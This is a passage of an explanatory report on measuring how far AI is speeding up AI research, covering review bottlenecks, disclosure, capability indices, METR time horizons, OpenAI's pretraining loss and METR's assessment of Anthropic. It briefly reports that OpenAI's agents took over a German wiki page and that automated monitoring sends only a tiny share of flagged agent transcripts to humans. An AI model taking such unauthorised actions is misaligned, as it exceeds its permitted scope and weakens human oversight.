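Each month, the number of ideas waiting for machines grows by 220, and the number of results waiting for a person to check them grows by 40. The number of improvements rises even less than the number of checked results, because the extra ideas are weaker on average. Adding machines alone would only lengthen the queue for checking.

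According to The Next Web, human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing much of the code, which the company called a case of Amdahl's law. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It says limits on computing power may also hold research back more as other obstacles disappear.

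Toner and colleagues describe a possible future in which research might go very fast but people remain central to it, because further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. A company could watch for these new bottlenecks by tracking how its researchers' tasks change, since a fixed list of tasks would miss them.

Activity figures can also understate acceleration. Under Amdahl's law, raising AI's share of the work from 90% to 95% doubles the maximum speed-up, from tenfold to twentyfold. Chan and colleagues warn that automating a final bottleneck could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics.

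### Records that would reveal a bottleneck

A company could check for a shortage of computing power by measuring how long experiments wait for machines. If agents write code faster and the wait keeps growing, more code will do little to speed up research. Waiting times can mislead, though, because researchers may stop submitting experiments when the queue is long, or agents may fill it with experiments of little value. The company would also need to know how important the delayed experiments were.

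Review times would show whether work is piling up for people to check. A company could record when an agent finishes a job, when someone starts checking it and how long the check takes. If reviews get shorter, the AI's work may be better, or people may be checking it less carefully. Chan and colleagues' defect metric could separate these explanations, because careless reviews would leave more faults to be found later.

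Companies can also avoid a bottleneck by reviewing less. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. Automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, but only about 50 reach a human reviewer. Although this monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour rather than research mistakes, it shows how little of the agents' work people could read.

The most informative record may be the share of experiments that lead to a change in a final training run. In the example above it falls from 10% to 5%, which shows that the extra experiments are less productive. A falling share isn't always bad, because cheap experiments can be worthwhile even if few succeed. The company should also record how much each change improves the model or reduces the computation it needs, because ten small changes may be worth less than one large one.

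Toner and colleagues suggest several other records that come closer to AI's real contribution:

- The ratio of computation spent on experiments designed mainly by people to computation spent on experiments designed mainly by AI would show how far managers trust AI's judgement.
- The share of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author would give it credit for research results instead of lines of code.
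- The gap between the best model inside a company and the best one it has released might widen if the internal model gave the company a valuable advantage in research.

Most of these figures would arrive only after AI has changed how the company works. Toner and colleagues consider two kinds of evidence especially valuable and easy to collect now: measurements of research progress, and researchers' impressions of where AI still needs their help.

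### The case for disclosure

Toner and colleagues want better access to these records because a major acceleration could happen inside AI companies with few visible effects. Outsiders might learn of it only when the resulting systems began operating outside the companies. Faster research could also widen the gap between the models available to the public and those the companies keep internal.

Voluntary disclosure is patchy, partly because companies often have little incentive to spend money collecting the data. Details of how they use AI in research can also be commercially sensitive, and they may choose figures that help attract investors. A company that fears government intervention may instead understate how much it has automated, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies also decide which events to publish. Fortune (2026) reports that just before OpenAI released its September figures,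 evidence emerged that it had not disclosed an incident in which its agents took over a German wiki page.

Legally requiring companies to disclose figures would make it harder for them to publish only favourable ones. Toner and colleagues say that recent transparency rules in the European Union and California cover little of research automation. They suggest that companies could give detailed figures to the government in confidence and publish more general ones. The US government could require disclosure under existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act, or create new ones.

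Mandatory disclosure also has drawbacks. Some workshop participants with government experience found that AI companies were willing to share information informally. Strict rules could give company lawyers more control over what staff tell officials, and could commit companies to measurements that soon become outdated. The participants generally supported more transparency but disagreed about how much should be mandatory. Toner and colleagues also recommend protecting employees who report alarming but legal activities, since most whistleblower laws cover only illegal conduct.

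Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect some metrics confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. The capital share would be a good first metric, because companies already have the accounts and the figure doesn't reveal specific research methods. The distribution of computation is much more sensitive, since it shows competitors how much computing power a company has and how productively the company uses it. Companies would also need common definitions. If one counted infrastructure engineers as researchers and another didn't, their figures for agent use per researcher wouldn't be comparable.

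OpenAI supports requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, but also wants to protect security and proprietary information. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But access doesn't guarantee publication. When METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence in October, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster.

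## How is the pace of progress read from the models themselves?

Once a company releases a model, anyone can test it without access to the company's staff or records. Analysts mainly track capability indices, time horizons and pretraining loss, and look for a change in how fast the best result on each improves. Outsiders can produce the first two measures themselves, but they depend on the companies for the pretraining loss of closed models.

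### How a capability index works

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress. When it is new, nearly every model fails it, and within a year or two the best models get almost everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which predicts each score from three numbers:

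score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α together by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

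Two models can be compared even if they took different sets of tests, as long as the sets overlap. If an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links them.

The units are arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Among models trained with the same methods, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a roughly constant number of points, so the index works like a logarithmic scale of effective compute.

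### Reading a change of pace from the index

The best score on the public index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The pace since then looks constant, at about 15 points a year. The record rose 13.4 points from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and another 12.5 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The index therefore shows one increase in speed and no clear sign of a second, but Epoch AI collected these data on 1 September 2026, and they include no GPT-6 model.

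It is clearer that progress has accelerated than what shape the curve takes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the next six months. It found acceleration in three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so the test couldn't rule out compounding.

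Analysts can also detect an acceleration that isn't there. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations where there was none. If the pace really doubled in one period out of four and the method always detected it, fewer than half of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

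The best score in the industry can also hide differences between companies, because the record can pass from one company to another. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 reasoning models that set a new record. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the industry's acceleration was really OpenAI's. On this reading, Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and each company has accelerated once.

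### Saturation and tuning

The index is least precise for the newest models, because few benchmarks are hard enough to distinguish between them. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1, a model from December 2024, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. At the current rate, 6.4 points is more than five months of progress. Faulty questions also make the best models hard to tell apart. If 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, the best models will all score near 95%, even as they improve.

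Nearly all models score close to zero on new benchmarks, so there is little information about how hard these benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates their difficulty.

Companies also train their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, which raises the index more than the models' usefulness. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. A constant amount of tuning would raise scores without changing the slope, but a growing amount would look like acceleration.

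The choice of benchmarks affects the measured pace. In its April study, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures. Those three consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The study found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, where a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Companies had not focused their training on such conditions. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the study could have missed a real change.

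### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon has more natural units than an index. METR has people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The model may finish a task of that length in minutes.

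The horizon doubled about every seven months until 2024 and about every four months after that, a rise from about 1.7 to 3 doublings per year. The pace would increase further only if the doubling time fell again.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. Three more doublings would take the best models to about 39 hours by November 2026, or roughly a working week. This is an extrapolation, and horizons this long are difficult to measure.

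### Why long horizons are hard to measure

The curve is well determined only if the suite has many tasks about as long as the horizon. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are 20 tasks of eight hours each, and a model's odds of success fall by 45% whenever task length doubles. The model's horizon is about 16 hours if it completes 13 of the 20, and about 28 hours if it completes 15. The two additional successes add more than three months of apparent progress.

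Longer tasks would help, but paying people to spend weeks on each one is slow and expensive. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and METR estimated how long people would take to complete them. If such an estimate is off by a factor of two, the resulting horizon could be off by one doubling, or four months of progress.

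Some of the trend's regularity also comes from assuming the S-shaped curve. *How to game the METR plot* argues that under this assumption, a model that solves one more task will almost certainly continue the exponential trend. Its author could calculate horizons from the models' overall accuracy alone. The essay adds that developers are trying to improve on this kind of task. This criticism applies more to the smoothness of the trend than to its direction, since the models do solve more and longer tasks.

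In its update, METR also tested models on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but judgement lagged behind coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Time horizons can therefore grow rapidly while progress remains slow on the parts of research that are hardest to check.

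Ho and colleagues found that a model's score on their index explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, and training aimed at such tasks would raise both.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss doesn't depend on whether a task is too easy or too hard. Researchers often report it as perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss. If the logarithm is natural, a loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.7, which means that on average the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely options. At a loss of 0.76, that number is 2.1.

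In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text. He argues that progress in prediction is the key trend to follow, because the other methods of building AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. On test text from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss, or prediction error, of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

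Cotra and Denain identified a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before it and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They left out a model that OpenAI had not released. At the faster rate, the loss would take five or six months to fall from 0.76 to the range OpenAI mentions, compared with about three years at the slower rate.

The sevenfold ratio is high in large part because progress in the earlier period was slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model that reached 0.76 in 2026, the loss fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year. The recent rate is three to four times that average.

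### Why a slowdown would be normal

Scaling laws describe how loss falls as training computation grows. A common form is L = E + A/X^a, where L is the loss, X is effective compute, and A and a are constants. E is the loss that no model can remove, because nobody could predict every word of a text. Each doubling of effective compute removes the same percentage of the loss above E, which is a smaller amount each time. So when effective compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, the loss falls more slowly every year.

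If 0.4 of the loss is removable and each year's ordinary growth in effective compute removes 5.5% of what remains of that part, the loss falls by 0.022 in the first year, 0.021 in the second and 0.020 in the third. A fall of 0.156 in one year would require almost nine years' worth of ordinary growth. Such a sudden change is hard to explain by slightly faster research alone. It suggests that OpenAI's earlier rate was unusually slow, that its training changed a great deal in 2026, or both.

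gw's explanation, that OpenAI solved a long-standing problem with pretraining and then caught up, fits this pattern. gw cites a remark by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this is the main cause, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. If AI's help is the main cause, the fast rate is more likely to continue.

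### Computation, data or algorithms?

A fall in loss can come from more computation or from better training methods, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 14 months later. More computation had therefore already produced a loss that OpenAI's main series of models reached only in 2026. To separate the causes, an analyst would need to know how much computation went into each of the 13 models, and ideally how well the older training methods would have worked with the newer amounts of computation.

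Better algorithms can reach the same loss with less computation. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation. Because this comparison holds the result fixed, the whole difference in computation counts as software progress, including any part that comes from better data.

Better data may contribute more to progress than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on selected combinations of publicly known training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.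 This is far below Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, but the experiment used small models and public methods, and some improvements work better at larger scales.

Patel and Han didn't compare their models by loss because the models were trained on different data. The same problem affects OpenAI's record. A company that adds more code to its training data will probably get a lower loss on a test made of code, even if the model is no better at anything else. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the test code, newer models might also get a lower loss on it because they were trained on similar AI-written code.

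OpenAI admits that the test set for this measurement is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into pieces when it introduced GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the first line too flat, unless OpenAI corrected for it. But OpenAI made the change in 2024, so it can't by itself explain a break in 2026.

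### When loss and capability disagree

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed, while their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 126 to 153. In 2026 the loss fell quickly, but the index kept rising at roughly its previous pace. Loss therefore did not reflect most of the progress in the first period and may exaggerate the change in the second.

Reinforcement learning explains much of the earlier gap. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, this 22-point difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

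On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that the more recent disagreement arises because models differ in how well they use the extra text they write before answering, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss doesn't measure this skill, but benchmark scores depend on it. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a note that received less review than its usual reports. Another possibility is that reinforcement learning now contributes less than in 2025 and better pretraining has made up the difference.

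It is also unclear how much a given fall in loss adds to a model's useful abilities. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 may add much more than one from 0.91 to 0.87, or much less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, comments that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve next to OpenAI's. Loss falls over time in both. Changes in the slope of one company's curve are more informative than differences between the two companies' numbers, which aren't directly comparable because they depend on the test text and on how each company divides it into pieces.

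Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to OpenAI's proposal to base limits on AI development on loss, because it leaves out much of what makes models capable and companies could easily game it. For example, a company could stay above a minimum permitted loss by excluding text similar to the test set from its training data. A limit would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

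The first objection applies equally to measuring acceleration. If AI mostly speeds up work on reinforcement learning, capabilities could improve much faster while the loss curve stays the same. Gaming is less of a concern for past data, because companies had no limit to evade, but it would become a serious concern if regulators started using the measure.

### Removing the growth in computation

All three measures mix software progress with growth in computation. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues look at families of models that a company trained with the same methods but different amounts of computation, which shows how much capability computation alone adds. They subtract that contribution from the total rise in capability and attribute the rest to software.

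Their average estimate is equivalent to about 9.2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each tenfold increase in computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training computation grows fivefold a year, which adds about 6.4 points. The index rises by 14 points a year, so software accounts for the other 7.6. Computation would have to grow by a factor of 10^(7.6/9.2), or about 6.6, to produce the same gain, so software efficiency grows by that factor each year.

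If the index started to rise by 28 points a year while computation grew at the same rate as before, software would account for 21.6 of those points, 2.9 times as many as before. If computation grew 25-fold a year instead, it would account for 12.9 points and software for 15.1, only twice as many as before. An analyst who didn't know about the extra computation would overestimate how much software progress had accelerated.

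Ho and colleagues had suitable data for only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the results differ widely. The table repeats the calculation with the lowest, average and highest estimates of what computation adds:

| Points per tenfold increase in computation | Points a year left for software | Growth in software efficiency per year | Software speed-up if the index rose 28 points a year |
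|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 (LLaMA 3.1) | 9.4 | 27-fold | 2.5 times |
| 9.2 (average) | 7.6 | 6.6-fold | 2.9 times |
| 11.0 (LLaMA 2) | 6.3 | 3.8-fold | 3.2 times |

Estimates of how fast software is progressing are very uncertain, but estimates of how much that progress has sped up vary much less, because the same assumption affects both periods. Analysts still need to know how quickly computation grew in each period, and the long-run average of fivefold a year may not apply to any one company's latest models.

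The method also assumes that computation adds the same number of points at every scale and under every training method. It counts both better training data and better use of computation when a model answers as software progress. The calculation for pretraining loss is similar. An analyst estimates how much the extra computation would have lowered the loss under the old methods, and attributes the rest of the fall to better software and data.

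### Models the public hasn't seen

Public results lag behind the models that companies use internally. A constant delay wouldn't matter much. If every model came out four months after the company finished it, a change of pace would show up four months late but at its full size.

A changing delay before release distorts the apparent pace of progress. If a company's delay grows from two months to six over a year, its public models advance by only eight months' worth of internal progress. Even if internal progress were 50% faster that year, the public models would show no acceleration. If the delay shrank instead, steady internal progress would look like an acceleration.

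The gap between public and unreleased models is sometimes small. METR included unreleased models in its chart of Anthropic's internal capability index, which had been rising by about 29 points a year. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of these models share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at that rate. But public indices can miss important models. Epoch AI's data have no entry for Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic's scores jumped. OpenAI's chart shows a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model.

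The number of releases can also affect the results. A company that releases small updates every month will set more records than one that releases a large update twice a year, even if both improve equally fast. Epoch AI checked for this by repeating its April analysis with daily values instead of one value per release, and its main conclusions held.

### The three measures compared

| Measure | What it captures | Noise | Delay | How it can mislead |
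|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Performance across many benchmarks, including gains from reinforcement learning | About 6 points for the newest models, or five months of progress | Waits for a release and for scores on several benchmarks | Saturated benchmarks hide progress; more tuning looks like acceleration; the record can pass between companies |
| Time horizon | Length of mostly software tasks that a model can complete, in human working time | Large for the newest models, because a few long tasks can move the result by months | Waits for METR to get access, run the tests and add longer tasks | Estimated human times may be wrong; work that needs judgement improves more slowly |
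| Pretraining loss | How well a base model predicts text, before reinforcement learning | Precise in principle, but depends on a small test set and on how the company divides text | Available inside the company first; outsiders wait until it publishes | Misses reinforcement learning; a change in training data or a recovery from a stall can look like faster research |

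## Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and reviewing internal records. In its assessment of 5 November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI had probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic broadly agrees, but it removed much of the supporting evidence before publication.

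### What METR could see

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on staff numbers, AI use and training computation. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

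Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees gained access. This put internal and public models on one timeline and avoided some of the distortion that release delays cause.

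METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computation between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

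### How much faster are the models improving?

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. A year at those speeds would bring about 16 months' or three years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

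The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes 1, which would mean no acceleration, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index.

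One of those assumptions is about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Suppose a company's best model scores 50% on an easy benchmark at the start, 50% on a medium one a year later, and 50% on a hard one a year after that. With these same scores, progress was steady if an analyst places the three benchmarks at 100, 115 and 130 points, but the pace of progress doubled in the second year if the analyst places the hard one at 145 instead.

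When METR varied its assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So the index alone doesn't rule out that progress has barely sped up. METR's confidence in a figure near 2 depends partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so a shared scale could hide some of its real progress. Tests that no company had trained for would help decide between these explanations.

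Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate before and after. The newer internal models make that explanation less plausible. Including them also raises the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the system card for a Haiku model.

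### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, as in METR's central figures, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and other changes alone would have brought the pace to 1.2. The additional help from AI since the reference period (March 2024 to October 2025) would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is not quite a doubling. A comparison with no AI at all would give a higher number, because AI was already helping somewhat during the reference period.

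METR is much more confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Steady exponential growth in computation adds about the same number of index points each year, so the pace would rise only if computation grew faster than before. METR reached this conclusion after reviewing Anthropic's training computation in each area, including pretraining and reinforcement learning.

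Tadepalli has argued that growth in research computation explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. A company can expand its experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster, and more experiments could produce more algorithmic improvements even if researchers got no help from AI. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which makes this possibility harder for outsiders to assess.

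Hiring may also have contributed. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speedup. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025, but that AI has since become the main cause. This shift is possible because a single improvement in how people work loses its effect as ideas get harder to find, so something has to keep adding research effort to sustain the faster pace. It would also explain why Anthropic credited human research for the faster progress before Mythos Preview. But Cotra notes that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit today are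 redacted.

The twelvefold speedup that staff reported adds little support for a doubling. It comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji on how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence.

For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

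### How METR could be wrong

METR gives reasons why the true acceleration could be lower than its estimate. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like a speed-up. This would fit nostalgebraist's reading of the public data, in which OpenAI accelerated in 2024 and Anthropic only a year later. Some of Anthropic's recent gains might then come from adopting methods that its competitors already had. Other factors could also matter more than METR thinks, which would reduce AI's share of the acceleration.

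The acceleration could also be higher than METR estimates, for example if Anthropic is closer to automating its research than the evidence suggests. This is hard to judge from benchmarks because the newest models have saturated many of them.

A larger uncertainty is what the benchmarks represent. They consist of well-specified tasks, and METR says the link to broader real-world abilities is uncertain. AI research includes many such tasks, but it also requires deciding which experiments are worth running. In METR's tests of judgement, models were improving more slowly than in coding. If choosing experiments becomes the bottleneck, models could keep improving twice as fast on benchmarks without speeding up research nearly as much.

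Even the redacted evidence that METR saw was not decisive. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and METR writes that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Publishing all of it would have let outsiders check METR's reasoning, but they might well have continued to disagree.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had already decided that a doubling of progress would be important. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. Cotra summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

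- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, instead of faster growth in computation or other inputs.

Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. That is a reasonable reading, but METR measured something slightly different. Its estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR also compared current progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, which may be higher. If it was 20% higher, progress at twice METR's average would be only 1.67 times the policy's baseline.

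The second condition is easier to meet, because the policy requires only that AI is a plausible cause. METR's estimate of 80%, though uncertain, clearly meets this standard. The first condition can be met before any acceleration appears, since expecting it is enough.

Anthropic's public position changed considerably between August and November. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company still estimated that AI had less than doubled the pace of its research. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

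The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

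This criticism is fair, because the uncertainty in Anthropic's estimate was much larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2. When a company's estimate is this close to a threshold, reporting only which side it falls on can mislead readers. Publishing the estimate and its range would be more informative.

METR published its view of the August report on the same day as its main assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. A doubling of progress is therefore compatible with low immediate risk. The concern is that later models could arrive sooner than the company can prepare for them.

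Days before METR published, Anthropic had amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It amended the prospectus again the next day. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company had now determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

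The two statements are consistent, as Zinner points out, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But together they make the determination weaker evidence than it might seem. Anthropic has announced that it expects a doubling, which is sufficient under its policy, but not that it has observed one with its current models.

Anthropic has since introduced a 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models to improve future AI, and has pushed back its next model. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the wait could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The immediate effect on research is probably small. If a model would otherwise help for three months before its successor arrives, a 14-day wait removes about 15% of that time, and researchers can still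 use the previous model during the wait.

### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have defined similar thresholds in different terms. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set a "High" level for AI that helps its researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Its "Critical" level required fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

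Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels. A model reached one if people had used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past, but the framework set no numerical threshold for "substantially". A model reached the other if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

The same acceleration could meet some of these definitions but not others. A doubling would meet the first condition of Anthropic's policy and could count as "substantially faster" under Google DeepMind's, but it would be far below the fivefold speed in OpenAI's "Critical" level. AI could reach OpenAI's "High" level well before research speed doubles. If giving every researcher an engineering assistant doubled the company's research labour, and labour's exponent were 0.5, software progress would be about 1.4 times as fast and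 overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

A shared definition would make the companies' announcements easier to compare. It would need to specify the reference period, the measure of capability and whether an expected acceleration counts.

### Who changed their minds?

Cotra calls METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, partly because doubling overall progress requires a much larger researcher uplift, perhaps tenfold by Cotra's estimate. Cotra also thinks a naive projection from METR's findings points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the group behind AI 2027, had expected.

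Mowshowitz updated only slightly, towards faster progress and fewer bottlenecks. People inside the companies had been warning for some time that progress was accelerating, and Mowshowitz was surprised that METR and others had not expected a substantial effect. Anyone who had believed Anthropic's earlier estimate of at least 1.5 had much less to learn from METR than someone who, like Greenblatt, had expected at most 1.3.

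Much of this disagreement is about how far to trust AI companies. Their staff have better information than outsiders, but the companies benefit when investors believe their products are powerful. METR had no such interest in the result, so its assessment should matter most to people who had discounted the companies' claims. It matters less to people who doubt that benchmark scores measure research progress, because METR's public evidence is mainly those scores.

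Lorica considers the central finding significant despite its limits. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

### The dispute over the redactions

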